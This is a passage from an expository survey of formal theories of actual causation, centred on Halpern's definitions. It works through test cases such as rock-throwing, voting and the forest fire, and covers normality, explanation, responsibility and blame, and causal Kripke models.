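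The modified definition is easy to apply here because freezing gates at their actual values never helps. Repairing a component can only switch gates from failed to working, so freezing a gate can only keep it failed. A set of component failures is therefore a cause if repairing all of them saves the system and repairing all but one, whichever one is left out, does not. One example is a lock in Utrecht that opens for migrating fish. It fails to open if the electricity fails, or if both the public watching an online camera and the lock operator fail to react. If all three fail, the electricity failure and the public's failure to react are together a cause, because correcting both would open the lock and correcting only one would not.

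*Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) gives up certainty for speed on models in general. Earlier programs that stayed close to the definition handled only yes-or-no variables and needed all the equations. The paper's basic algorithm changes one variable at a time and keeps the most promising changes. It then adds a second change or a frozen variable to each of these, and repeats until the outcome disappears. In the rock-throwing model, cancelling Suzy's throw alone leaves the outcome unchanged, but at the second step the algorithm also freezes BH at 0 and finds that her throw was a cause.

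This takes polynomial time, but it can miss causes. It also needs a formula for how close a change has come to preventing the outcome, and Reyd and colleagues have no general method for writing one. A second algorithm works backwards from the outcome through the variables that directly affect it. They proved that the exact version finds every cause under the modified definition, and only those causes once it discards candidates that are not minimal. They tested their methods on models derived from a single scenario and on small random models, and found that the basic algorithm could approximate the full set of causes even when variables had many values or behaved randomly.

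### Four test cases

Critics of the updated definition mostly offered cases where it counts something as a cause that plainly was not one. The table gives the verdicts on the four best-known cases, two of which appear in more than one model. "Part" means the event is only part of a cause.

| Case | Event | Original and updated | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp with three switches | position of the odd switch | cause | no |
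| 17–2 vote, two candidates | a vote for the loser | no | no |
| 17–2–0 vote, three candidates | a vote for the runner-up | cause | no |
| Antidote but no poison | giving the antidote | cause | part |
| Railway, one variable for the track | flipping the switch | no | no |
| Railway, a variable for each blockage | flipping the switch | cause | part |

In Brad Weslake's example, a lamp has three switches, A, B and C, each of which can be set to −1, 0 or 1. The lamp is on when at least two switches are in the same position. The actual settings are A = 1 and B = C = −1. B and C are but-for causes of the lamp being on, since moving either one to 0 would put all three switches in different positions. A matches neither of the others and seems irrelevant.

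Under the original and updated definitions, though, A's position is a cause, because we can suppose that B was at 1, and then the lamp is on if A = 1 and off if A = 0. The modified definition does not let us move B, and as long as B and C match, the lamp stays on wherever A is, so A's position is not a cause. It is not part of a larger cause either, because turning the lamp off requires moving B or C, and moving either one alone is enough. The modified verdict is better.

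In Jonathan Livengood's example, candidate A beats B by 17 votes to 2, and all three definitions agree that the votes for B did not cause A's victory. If there is also a third candidate, C, who gets no votes, each vote for B becomes a cause of A's victory under the original and updated definitions. To see why, suppose that eight of A's supporters had voted for C, leaving A with 9 votes, B with 2 and C with 8. If one of B's supporters had also voted for C, A and C would have tied at 9, so under this contingency A's victory depends on that supporter's vote for B.

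Under the modified definition, the causes here are the smallest sets of votes whose change would have denied A the victory. Eight of A's supporters could have done it by switching to B, for a result of 9–10. Seven could not, even with the help of both of B's supporters, because A would still have had 10 votes and nobody else could have had more than 9. So the causes are the 24,310 sets of eight votes for A, and no vote for B is part of any of them.

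In his 2016 book, Halpern wrote that the modified and updated definitions agree on this case if parts of causes count as causes. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, pointed out that they do not, and Halpern responded with a variation of the case in which they do agree. The mistake favoured the updated definition, since it is hard to believe that a candidate with no votes makes the runner-up's supporters causes of their own defeat.

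In the next case, called bogus prevention, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison his victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people deny that the antidote caused the survival. If P means that there is poison, B that there is antidote and S that the victim survives, then S = ¬P ∨ B. The original and updated definitions make the antidote a cause, because survival depends on the antidote in the contingency where there is poison. Under the modified definition, the antidote is not a cause by itself, but the antidote and the absence of poison together are a cause.

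Halpern thought this was not so unreasonable, since the victim would have died if both had been otherwise. But the equation is the same as in the forest fire where either the match or the lightning is enough, with the absence of poison in place of the match and the antidote in place of the lightning. If being part of a cause makes the lightning a cause in the ordinary sense, it makes the antidote one too. The modified definition avoids this counterexample only if we stop counting parts of causes as ordinary causes, and then it no longer fits our judgment about the fire.

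Ned Hall's railway case raises the same problem. An engineer flips a switch, which sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks meet again further on, so the train arrives either way. If the model has a single variable for which track the train takes, then none of the three definitions makes flipping the switch a cause of the arrival. Halpern and Hitchcock replaced that variable with two, LB and RB, for whether the left and right tracks are blocked. Neither is blocked. Under the original and updated definitions, flipping the switch is now a cause, because the flip would have mattered if the left track had been blocked.

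Halpern did not consider this a problem for the modified definition, and flipping the switch is not a cause by itself, but it is part of one. If the engineer had left the switch alone and the left track had been blocked, the train would not have arrived, and neither change alone would have stopped it. So the flip and the clear left track together are a cause. The modified definition gives the right verdicts on the lamp and the vote without qualification, but its verdicts on the antidote and the railway are right only if we distinguish causes from parts of causes.

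### The choice of variables

The railway case also shows that a verdict can change when a modeller describes the same events with different variables. Halpern used this to defend the definitions, because he thought the extra variables often record something that matters.

He made the point with a second story about Weslake's lamp, in which the lamp is on when some position has no switch in it. With three switches and three positions, this happens exactly when two switches share a position, so the equation for the lamp does not change. But A's position now seems to matter, since A is one of the switches that leave position 0 empty.

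We can tell the two stories apart by adding variables for how the lamp works. For the second story, let Nᵢ be 1 if no switch is at position i and 0 otherwise, so that the lamp is on if N₋₁, N₀ or N₁ is 1. In fact only N₀ is. Moving A from 1 to 0 would fill position 0 but empty position 1, so the lamp would stay on. But if we freeze N₁ at its actual value of 0, the same move turns the lamp off, so A's position is a cause under the modified definition. For the first story, the natural variables represent whether at least two switches are at a given position. B and C are both at −1 wherever A is, so A's position is not a cause.

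This is a good answer for the lamp, because the two stories describe different wiring. It works less well for the forest fire. Suppose either the match or the lightning is enough to start the fire, and add three variables for how it started: by lightning only, by the match only, or by both. It actually started by both, so the first two variables are 0. If we freeze them at 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire. This makes the lightning a full cause under the modified definition, where before it was only part of one.

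If we instead add only the variable for "match only", then under all three definitions the lightning is a cause and the match is not part of any cause. The model now works like the one in which Suzy's rock arrives first, with the lightning in Suzy's place.

An anonymous reviewer suggested the example, and Halpern called the result a feature. He argued that someone who puts "match only" in the model cares only whether the fire was due to lightning. But the arsonist's lawyer cares about exactly that, so she has a reason to propose the variable. The definitions give no grounds for judging her model worse than the prosecutor's. In 2008, Halpern claimed only that the formalism can make clear how two such models differ on this point.

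Whether something counts as a cause can even depend on which values a variable can take. Suppose company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant in a river and company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the original and updated definitions, B is not a cause if A could only have dumped 100 kilograms or none, but it is a cause if A could also have dumped, for example, 50. Under the modified definition, A alone is the cause in either model, because the amounts A could have dumped instead don't affect whether B is a cause.

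In fault trees, this sort of redescription doesn't change the modified definition's verdicts. Caltais and colleagues found that, under the original and updated definitions, two fault trees that fail in exactly the same circumstances can have different causes because their intermediate gates differ. Under the modified definition, the causes among the components depend only on which combinations of failures bring the system down. The variables that changed the verdict on the forest fire can't appear in these fault trees, because "match only" means "match and not lightning" and the trees have no "not". Under the modified definition, then, a disputed verdict often depends on whether a "not" like this one belongs in the model.

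### Normality

Adding variables does not help when two stories have the same equations and neither has any mechanism left to describe. The stories of the victim's survival and the forest fire are an example, so no definition that uses only the equations can treat the antidote and the lightning differently. Halpern and Pearl dealt with such cases in 2005 by setting aside some contingencies as far-fetched. In 2008, Halpern argued that this approach could not work if a contingency counts as far-fetched regardless of what actually happened.

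Halpern added to the model a ranking of situations by how normal they are, and allowed only contingencies that are more normal than what actually happened. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who observed that when people imagine how an event might not have happened, they tend to change what was unusual and leave the routine parts alone. For example, suppose a man always leaves work at 5:30 and gets home at 6:00, but one day heavy traffic delays him until 6:10. Leaving at 5:20 would also have got him home on time, but people blame the traffic.

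Halpern and Hitchcock later developed the idea in a form that also applies to the modified definition. They required the situation that shows something to be a cause, with the cause removed and the contingency in place, to be at least as normal as the actual one. In the forest fire, this situation is a day with no lightning and no arson, which is more normal than what happened, so the lightning's status does not change. For the antidote, it is a world in which somebody poisons the coffee and the bodyguard does nothing. Halpern thought this world was arguably not comparable in normality with the actual one. It therefore does not meet the requirement, and the antidote is neither a cause nor part of one.

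All three definitions need the ranking to handle one case. Suppose the assassin does poison the coffee, but only because the bodyguard has put in the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. Without the antidote there would have been no poison, and the victim would have survived anyway, so it seems wrong to say that the antidote saved him. But if we freeze the poison at its actual value and remove the antidote, he dies, so the antidote is a cause of his survival under all three definitions. The ranking rules this out, because a world with poison and no antidote contradicts how the assassin behaves in the story.

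A similar argument applies to Hall's own model of the railway, which has variables for whether the train went down the left track and whether it went down the right one. If we freeze "left" at 0 and suppose that the engineer did not flip the switch, the train takes neither track and never arrives. The flip is therefore a cause under all three definitions. But it is abnormal for a train not to take the left track when the switch is set to the left, so we can dismiss this situation.

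This reply causes a problem in the rock-throwing example. The modified definition relies on a situation in which Billy's rock misses an intact bottle, which looks as abnormal as a train ignoring its switch. Anyone who combines the modified definition with a ranking therefore has to explain why Billy's miss is normal enough and the train's disappearance is not. One could say that rocks often miss and trains rarely vanish, but the story describes Billy's throw as perfectly accurate.

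Schumacher found another difficulty, in a case where both tracks are blocked and the engineer flips the switch. The original and updated definitions count the flip as a cause of the train's failure to arrive, because the flip would have made a difference if the left track had been clear. The normality ranking cannot exclude this contingency, since a clear track is more normal than a blocked one. As Halpern replied, the flip is not a cause under the modified definition. But it is again part of a cause, together with the blocked left track, and the ranking cannot remove that verdict either.

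Normality seems to affect how people choose causes, and it handles the antidote example better than the equations alone can. But the modeller must then also judge what is normal, and two people who agree on all the equations may still disagree about that.

### A rival definition

The arguments so far all test definitions against intuitions about cases. Beckers objected to this method in 2021. In his view, researchers typically find an example that an existing definition gets wrong and then design a new definition to handle it, and this cannot lead to agreement because there are too many examples and even more intuitions about them.

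Beckers returned to the NESS test, an idea from legal theory that Pearl had started from, which says that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. He combined six precise meanings of "sufficient" with two of "necessary" to get twelve definitions. One of them is equivalent to Halpern's modified definition, and none is equivalent to the original or the updated one. This is some of the best evidence for the modified definition, because it does not depend on anyone's judgment about the antidote or lamp examples.

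Beckers preferred another of the twelve. He called some facts directly sufficient for an outcome if setting the variables to those values guarantees the outcome, whatever values all the other variables take. The facts are strongly sufficient if a chain of such steps leads from them to the outcome. X = x is then a cause if two things are true:

- X = x and some other actual facts are strongly sufficient for the outcome along some chain.
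- If we replace x with some other value, they are no longer sufficient along that chain or any part of it.

Suzy's throw is a cause because it guarantees her hit, which guarantees that the bottle shatters, while Billy's throw gives no such guarantee. In Weslake's lamp, the switch whose position differs from the other two is not a cause. In the forest fire where either the match or the lightning is enough, each is a cause, not just part of one.

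Beckers's definition does better than the modified one in a case that Rosenberg and Glymour raised against Halpern. A gang leader orders his men to join him in shooting someone, and they are certain to obey. They all fire at once, and any one of the shots would have killed the victim. Without the leader there would have been no shots, so he is a but-for cause. Under the modified definition, his men are not even parts of a cause, because changing what the leader did would have prevented the death on its own. Rosenberg and Glymour called this "morally intolerable". Under Beckers's definition, each man's shot is a cause, since it guarantees the death whatever anyone else does. Halpern could reply by adding variables for who fired, as in the forest fire, and each man's shot would then be a cause under his definition too. But it is odd to need these variables before a man who shot someone counts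 as a cause of the death.

Beckers's definition also gives a more stable verdict when the loaded gun case changes slightly. Suppose again that A loads a gun that B never fires and C shoots the prisoner, but now C shoots only because B does not. If B had fired an unloaded gun, C would not have shot, and the prisoner would have lived. Under the modified definition, A's loading of the gun is therefore part of a cause, along with B's failure to shoot, although it was not part of a cause in the original case. Under Beckers's definition, loading the gun is a cause only if B fires it, regardless of why C shoots.

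Another of his examples does not support him. Five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up or stay by the campfire. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree and the first disagrees with them, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so the group goes. Halpern and Beckers both thought that only the first two votes should be causes. Under the modified definition, only the first vote is a cause by itself, but the second forms a cause together with any one of the votes to stay, so all five votes are causes or parts of causes. Halpern had to add variables for the three rules to get the verdict he wanted.

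Beckers's definition does not give this verdict without extra variables, although he claimed it does. The first vote and the three votes to stay together guarantee the round-up, however the second person votes. If she votes to go, she agrees with the first, and if she votes to stay, the last four agree and the first person's choice wins. If the third person had voted to go, the round-up would not be guaranteed, because the second could vote to stay and the majority would then keep everyone at the campfire. So the third person's vote to stay is a cause of the round-up under Beckers's definition too, as are the fourth and fifth people's votes.

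Beckers's definition also doesn't solve the antidote example, where the antidote guarantees survival just as the lightning guarantees the fire, and it makes flipping the railway switch a full cause in the model with blocked tracks. In some models, it even makes X = x a cause of an outcome that would not depend on X however we set the other variables. Beckers thought that either verdict was plausible there, but anyone who believes that causes must be able to make a difference will find this hard to accept. His definition still seems better than the modified one for the gang example and the variations on the loaded gun, but its advantage is smaller than he claimed, and it needs a ranking of normality as much as the others do.

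Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, went further and tried to derive a definition from the purpose of causal claims, without appealing to cases. He argued that causal claims help people learn and communicate a causal model. He reasoned that the simplest model that fits the data may be wrong, so we should also consider versions of it with some connections removed. He counted X = x as a cause if the outcome depends on it in a suitable simplified version.

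In the rock-throwing model, the simplification removes the connection between Billy's hit and the bottle, so the bottle may or may not shatter without Suzy's hit. Her throw is then a cause because the bottle might have survived without it. This definition gives almost the same verdicts as an earlier one of his, which suggests that intuitions about cases are less arbitrary than his 2021 objection implied, although the agreement would be stronger evidence if someone else had found it. The argument also depends on his view of what causal claims are for, and a court deciding liability may have little use for a simpler model.

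## How does an agent's uncertainty enter the original framework?

Every verdict so far has taken the equations and the context as given. But people often ask about causes because they don't know what happened, and a jury may need to consider what a defendant knew when he acted. In their first paper, Halpern and Pearl dealt with uncertainty by adding to the ordinary causal model a set of the situations that an agent cannot rule out, without using box or diamond operators.

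### Epistemic states

An agent's epistemic state is the set K of causal settings she considers possible. She knows a claim if it is true in every setting in K. When the likelihood of the settings matters, K comes with a probability distribution Pr.

The settings in K can differ in their contexts or in their equations. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, gave the example of a doctor who may not know whether his patient has high blood pressure, which is a fact about the context, or what a drug's side effects are, which the equations describe. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, pointed out that we can always treat doubt about the equations as doubt about the context by adding an exogenous variable that determines which equations apply. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, used such a variable for the forest fire. If it is 1, either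 the lightning or the match is enough to start the fire, and if it is 2, both are needed. Somebody who doesn't know how wet the wood is doesn't know the value of this variable.

In modal terms, K is the set of worlds accessible from the actual one, and "knows" is the box operator. An accessibility relation gives every world its own set of accessible worlds, but K is a single set, so it cannot represent someone who is unsure what another person knows.

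### Explanation

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors observed that what explains something to one person may not explain it to another. Suppose Mr Johansson has lung cancer. His years in asbestos manufacturing may explain this to a stranger, but not to somebody who knew about his job all along. Halpern and Pearl therefore defined explanation relative to K. In the version Halpern later settled on, X = x explains φ relative to K if it meets these conditions:

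- EX1(a): in every setting in K where X = x and φ are both true, at least one conjunct of X = x is part of a cause of φ.
- EX1(b): [X←x]φ is true in every setting in K.
- EX2: no smaller selection of the events in X = x satisfies both EX1(a) and EX1(b).
- EX3: X = x and φ are both true in at least one setting in K.

The explanation is nontrivial if it also meets a fifth condition:

- EX4: in at least one setting in K, φ is true and X = x is not.

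K describes what the agent thinks before she learns that φ happened, so it can include settings in which φ is false. EX1(b) requires the explanation to guarantee φ in every setting in K. This may take a conjunction of several events, some of which may play no causal role in a given setting, so EX1(a) requires only one conjunct to be part of a cause. If EX4 fails, she could have inferred X = x from learning φ alone.

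### Explaining the broken bottle

Halpern and Pass illustrated the definition with a version of the rock-throwing story in which either rock may arrive first. Each context is labeled with three digits. The first is 1 if Suzy throws, the second is 1 if Billy throws, and the third gives the order of arrival if both throw: 1 if Suzy's rock arrives first, 2 if Billy's does, and 3 if they land together. In u₁₁₂, both children throw and Billy's rock arrives first. One rock is always enough to break the bottle.

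In this model, SH depends on BH in some contexts and BH depends on SH in others, so the model as a whole has a cycle. Chockler and Halpern noted that the equations need only be acyclic within each context, and these equations meet that condition.

Suppose an agent's epistemic state is K₁ = {u₁₁₁, u₁₁₂, u₁₀₁}. She knows that Suzy threw, but not whether Billy did, or whose rock was faster if so. The bottle shatters in all three contexts, with these causes:

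| Context | What happens | Cause of the shattering |
|---|---|---|
| u₁₁₁ | both throw, Suzy's rock arrives first | ST = 1 |
| u₁₁₂ | both throw, Billy's rock arrives first | BT = 1 |
| u₁₀₁ | only Suzy throws | ST = 1 |

Relative to K₁, the explanation is that both of them threw, ST = 1 ∧ BT = 1. We can check each condition:

- EX1(a) concerns only u₁₁₁ and u₁₁₂, where both threw. Suzy's throw is a cause in u₁₁₁ and Billy's is a cause in u₁₁₂.
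- EX1(b) holds because the bottle shatters in every context if both throw.
- EX2 holds because neither throw is enough by itself. Suzy's throw fails EX1(a) in u₁₁₂, where it is not part of any cause, and Billy's fails it in u₁₁₁.
- EX3 holds in u₁₁₁.
- EX4 holds in u₁₀₁, where the bottle shatters although Billy did not throw.

If we remove u₁₀₁, we are left with K₂ = {u₁₁₁, u₁₁₂}. The first four conditions hold for the same reasons, but EX4 fails, since both children throw in both contexts. The explanation is now trivial because the agent already knew that both had thrown. She doesn't know whose rock hit first, and she can't learn this from "both threw".

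If she knows instead that the rocks would land together, but not who threw, her epistemic state is K₃ = {u₀₀₃, u₁₀₃, u₀₁₃, u₁₁₃}, and each throw is an explanation by itself. In u₁₁₃, Suzy's throw is only part of a cause under the modified definition, but EX1(a) requires only that it be part of one. The conjunction of both throws is no longer an explanation, because EX2 excludes a conjunction when one of its conjuncts is sufficient.

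Now suppose the agent knows that Suzy's rock would be faster, but not who threw, so that K₄ = {u₀₀₁, u₁₀₁, u₀₁₁, u₁₁₁}. Suzy's throw is an explanation, but Billy's is not, because it is not part of a cause in u₁₁₁. "Billy threw and Suzy didn't" is also an explanation, because it holds only in u₀₁₁, where Billy's throw is the cause, and it would guarantee the shattering in all four contexts. This seems right, since anyone who knows that Suzy is faster needs to be told that she didn't throw.

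In the forest fire example, causes and explanations differ. Halpern (2024), in *Mathematical Explanations*, considered an agent who knows the equation for the fire but not whether there was lightning or a match. If either is enough for a fire, the modified definition counts only the conjunction as a cause, but each event alone is an explanation. If the fire needs both, each event is a cause, but only the conjunction is an explanation. That explanation is trivial by EX4, since an agent who knows that a fire needs both can infer both once she learns of the fire. A trivial explanation can still tell her why the fire happened if it had not occurred to her to draw the inference.

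### Partial explanations and a weakness

EX1 disqualifies an explanation that fails in even one context in K. Halpern therefore allowed partial explanations, which satisfy EX1 only with some probability. In K₄, if the four contexts are equally likely, Billy's throw guarantees the shattering with probability 1. Given that he threw and the bottle broke, his throw was part of a cause with probability 1/2, so it is a fairly weak partial explanation. Halpern also used probability to compare full explanations, preferring the one that is more likely given the outcome. If fires in a forest more often involve lightning than arson, lightning is the better explanation, other things being equal.

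Borner, in a doctoral thesis at Munich, listed several counterexamples to the definition, starting with an overdetermined forest fire, one with more causes than it needed. It is also easy to construct a counterexample from the rocks. Suppose Suzy's rock would arrive first, but the agent doesn't know whether Suzy had a rock in her hand (SR = 1), whether she made the throwing motion (ST = 1), or whether Billy threw. Suzy's rock hits if SR and ST are both 1. Let K contain all eight combinations. Then "Billy threw and Suzy had a rock" meets all five conditions:

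- If Suzy made the throw, her having a rock was a cause. If she didn't, Billy's throw was the cause. So EX1(a) holds.
- Billy's throw guarantees that the bottle shatters, so EX1(b) holds.
- Billy's throw alone fails EX1(a), and Suzy's having a rock alone fails EX1(b), so EX2 holds.
- Both are true in some contexts where the bottle shatters, and in another Suzy breaks it without Billy, so EX3 and EX4 hold.

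But this is a poor explanation. If Suzy made the throw, Billy's throw did nothing, and if she didn't, her rock did nothing. The definition accepts it because one conjunct can guarantee the outcome while another causes it.

### Sufficient causes

EX1(b) also has a counterpart that does not mention an agent. In his 2016 book Halpern defined a sufficient cause, because how readily people call something a cause depends partly on how easily other circumstances could have spoiled its effect. X = x is a sufficient cause of φ in (M, u) if

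- SC1: X = x and φ are both true in (M, u).
- SC2: some conjunct of X = x is part of a cause of φ in (M, u).
- SC3: [X←x]φ is true in (M, u′) for every context u′.

No strict subset of the events in X = x may also meet all three conditions. In u₁₁₁, for example, Suzy's throw is a sufficient cause, since the bottle shatters in any context if she throws. Billy's throw also satisfies SC3, but it was not part of a cause, so it fails SC2.

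SC3 differs from EX1(b) only in ranging over all contexts instead of those in K. Halpern was uneasy about this. Intuitively, he wrote, a sufficient cause also brings about its effect in other "nearby" contexts. But he had no measure of distance between contexts, so he started with all of them in the formal definition.

The difference matters even in simple models. Take the forest fire with the extra variable for whether the fire needs one source or both. Suppose lightning strikes dry wood, where one source is enough, and nobody drops a match. The lightning is a but-for cause of the fire but not a sufficient cause, because it would not start a fire in a context with wet wood and no match. Lightning and a match together would start a fire in every context, but that conjunction fails SC1 because nobody dropped a match. In this model, then, the fire has no sufficient cause other than itself.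 If we delete the contexts with wet wood, the lightning becomes a sufficient cause. The verdict depends on possibilities that had nothing to do with this fire, which is why Ding and colleagues later restricted SC3 to contexts that the modeller has marked as nearby.

### Degrees of responsibility

A person can also be more or less responsible for an outcome, even when everyone agrees about the facts. If Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0, each vote for him is a cause of his victory under the original definition, just as it would be if he won 6–5. Chockler and Halpern thought each voter was less responsible in the 11–0 case. They measured responsibility by how far the actual situation is from one in which the vote would have been decisive.

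If X = x is a cause of φ, its degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of variables that we must change from their actual values to get a contingency satisfying AC2. If X = x is not a cause, its degree of responsibility is 0. In the 11–0 vote, five other people have to switch to Mr G before each of the remaining six votes is decisive, so k = 5 and each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In the 6–5 vote, every vote for Mr B is already decisive, so k = 0 and the responsibility is 1.

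| Case | Event | k | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 vote | a vote for the winner | 5 | 1/6 |
| 6–5 vote | a vote for the winner | 0 | 1 |
| Forest fire, both needed | the lightning | 0 | 1 |
| Forest fire, either enough | the lightning | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two rocks landing together | Suzy's throw | 1 | 1/2 |
| Suzy's rock arriving first | Suzy's throw | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy's rock arriving first | Billy's throw | none | 0 |

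Unlike the original definition, the measure distinguishes the two forest fires. It also fits the modified definition in the voting case, because the smallest causes of an 11–0 victory under that definition are sets of six votes, and each vote is one sixth of the set.

Suzy's responsibility is 1 when her rock arrives first because we can hold Billy's hit at its actual value, 0, without changing anything. This again relies on the odd situation in which Billy's perfectly aimed rock misses an intact bottle. Chockler and Halpern considered ruling that situation out. If we do, the nearest contingency is one in which Billy doesn't throw, and Suzy's responsibility drops to 1/2, although she broke the bottle alone.

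A voter's degree of responsibility also depends on the choice of variables. Suppose five of Mr B's eleven supporters always vote as a bloc, and the modeller represents the bloc with a single variable. Then changing that variable turns 11–0 into 6–5, and each of the other six voters has responsibility 1/2 instead of 1/6. That may be the right answer if the bloc really makes one decision, but the formula counts variables rather than people or decisions.

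Computing the degree of responsibility is not much harder than checking whether something is a cause. Deciding whether a contingency with at most k changes exists is a Σ₂ problem, as is checking a cause under the original definition. A binary search can therefore find the smallest k by solving only about log n such problems. Engineers can use the degree to measure redundancy. If a system must reach a certain condition at some point and does so in three of its states, each state has responsibility 1/3, and the system would still meet the requirement if any two of them failed.

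### Degrees of blame

Responsibility depends on what happened, while blame depends on what the agent had reason to expect. Chockler and Halpern defined the degree of blame for setting X to x as the expected degree of responsibility. The expectation runs over the settings that the agent considered possible before acting:

blame = Σ Pr(M, u) × (responsibility of X = x for φ in (M, u) once X is set to x), summed over all (M, u) in K

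Suppose ten excellent marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle had a live round, the other nine had blanks, and none of the men knew who had the live round. The man who had it has responsibility 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But before firing, each man considered ten situations equally likely, and his own shot would kill in only one of them. So each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

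If a marksman thinks that his rifle has the live round with probability p, his blame is p, whatever it actually holds. A marksman who is wrongly certain that he has a blank can therefore have responsibility 1 and blame 0. If he is wrongly certain that he has the live round, he has responsibility 0 and blame 1.

Suzy's case needs the fractions. At the moment she throws, she thinks four situations equally likely:

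- Billy has already broken the bottle, so her responsibility will be 0.
- Billy throws extra hard and the rocks land together, so it will be 1/2.
- Both throw and her rock arrives first, so it will be 1.
- Billy doesn't throw, so it will be 1.

Her degree of blame is (0 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5/8. If we don't allow Billy's rock to miss an intact bottle, the third term drops to 1/2, and so does her degree of blame.

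The doctor's case shows why it matters which epistemic state we use. He gives a patient a drug that kills people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. If the doctor had no idea that the drug could do this, no setting in his K contains such a death, and his degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could argue that the side effect was in the medical literature and the doctor should have known. If one patient in five has high blood pressure, his blame relative to what he should have known about the drug is 1/5. The lawyer could add that a competent doctor who knew this would have measured the patient's blood pressure. Relative to what he would have known after that test, his blame is 1.

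Chockler and Halpern also considered the doctor's epistemic state after the death, when he would think it more likely that the treatment was the cause. According to them, legal theorists have treated all three states as relevant: what the agent knew beforehand, what he should have known, and what he knew afterwards. The definition gives a number for each, and the court chooses which one to use. This seems sensible, since most of the argument in such a trial would be about that choice.

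Chockler and Halpern did not intend this as an account of moral blame. They agreed that Truman was partly responsible, and to blame, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but said that judging the morality of his decision also requires considering his alternatives and their likely outcomes. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) added a utility function on outcomes to the epistemic state and used it to define degrees of blameworthiness and intention.

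### Explaining mathematical facts

Mathematical truths are a problem for this account. A theorem is true in every causal setting, so by the definition of knowledge every agent already knows it and could not learn it. But people do ask why a mathematical fact is true, and they learn something from the answer. In 2024 Halpern gave the example of asking why 4373 is the sum of two squares. One answer is that 62² + 23² = 4373. Another is that 4373 is a prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. He thought the second answer was arguably better for people who know Fermat's theorem that an odd prime is the sum of two squares exactly when it leaves that remainder.

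Halpern took his solution from epistemic logic, where several logicians had allowed "impossible" possible worlds. Someone shown a 200-digit prime may reasonably consider it possible that the number isn't prime, even though no consistent world is like that. Halpern included impossible settings of this kind in K.

Let P = 1 mean that 4373 is an odd prime, Q = 1 that it leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, and S = 1 that it is the sum of two squares. The agent knows that Q = 1, since that is easy to check, and she knows Fermat's theorem, so in all her models S = Q whenever P = 1. She doesn't know whether 4373 is prime. She also doesn't know whether it would be the sum of two squares if it weren't prime, because some composite numbers with remainder 1 are (25) and some aren't (33). So she considers two models. If P = 0, then S = 0 in M₁ and S = 1 in M₂.

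| Setting | P | Q | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₁, prime | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M₁, not prime | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| M₂, prime | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M₂, not prime | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Relative to these four settings, P = 1 ∧ Q = 1 is an explanation of S = 1. In both settings where 4373 is prime, Q = 1 is a but-for cause, since a prime with another remainder would not be a sum of two squares. The conjunction guarantees S = 1 in all four settings. P = 1 alone fails EX1(a) in M₂, where S would be 1 anyway, and Q = 1 alone fails EX1(b) in M₁. The explanation is nontrivial because S = 1 in the last row of the table, although 4373 is not prime there.

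Halpern then argued that the sum 62² + 23² is not a full explanation. He added a variable D for whether this sum equals 4373, set S = 1 whenever D = 1, and kept the old equations otherwise. If 4373 is prime and D = 1, then D = 1 is not a cause of S = 1, because Fermat's theorem would guarantee S = 1 even if D were 0. He concluded that D = 1 fails EX1(a).

But EX1(a) requires only that D = 1 be part of a cause, which it is in every setting. If 4373 is prime, D = 1 ∧ Q = 1 is a cause under the modified definition, because changing both D and Q to 0 makes S = 0 and changing only one of them does not. If 4373 is not prime, D = 1 is a but-for cause in M₁ and part of the cause D = 1 ∧ P = 0 ∧ Q = 1 in M₂, where S becomes 0 only if we change all three. D = 1 also meets the other conditions, so the sum is a full explanation by Halpern's own definition.

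He could avoid this result by requiring a conjunct to be a cause by itself. But then, under the modified definition, lightning would no longer explain a forest fire when an arsonist might also have dropped a match, which is why he allowed extra conjuncts. His other reason for preferring the theorem still holds, because someone who has not done the arithmetic should think it much more likely that 4373 is prime than that these two squares add up to 4373.

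### What K cannot cause

K affects what counts as an explanation and how much blame somebody deserves, but not what happens, because the equations of a causal model contain only the model's own variables and K is not one of them. Adding a rainy context to the set that Alice considers possible before her trip to London, or removing one, does not change the solution of the equations in the actual context, so it does not change whether she packs the umbrella. The causes of her packing also stay the same, because AC1 to AC3 mention only the model and the context. Similarly, the doctor's ignorance lowers his blame but cannot be among the causes of his prescribing the drug, even though he would not have prescribed it if he had known.

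Halpern and Pass wanted to allow claims like "If Alice believed that the vaccine was effective, she would take it", and proposed a more general definition of causation that can apply to beliefs. In the original framework, the modeller can represent a belief only by adding an endogenous variable for it, and nothing connects that variable with K. In the umbrella example, the variable could take the value "Alice thinks that it may rain" while K contains no context with rain, so the modeller has to prevent such mismatches by hand.

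## How are the definitions carried over to many possible worlds?

A causal Kripke model includes the possible worlds, whereas the epistemic state K is separate from the causal model. In a causal Kripke model, an equation at one world can refer to variables at another. Ding and colleagues introduced these models at a conference in 2023 and published a longer version in the journal *Synthese* in 2025.

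### A model spread over several worlds

One example comes from chess. If not for the rule against moving into check, a player could move either her king or a knight, but no other piece. The king could step to either of two squares, but it would be in check on both. She therefore has to move the knight, partly because of what would be true in two positions that will never arise.

A causal Kripke model M = (S, W, R, F) has four parts:

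- W is a finite set of worlds. In the example, w₀ is the current position, and w₁ and w₂ are the positions that the two king moves would produce.
- R is an accessibility relation. Here w₁ and w₂ are accessible from w₀, and there are no other links. R represents the king's moves and has nothing to do with what anyone knows.
- S lists the exogenous and endogenous variables, with the values that each can take at each world.
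- F contains one structural equation for each endogenous variable at each world.

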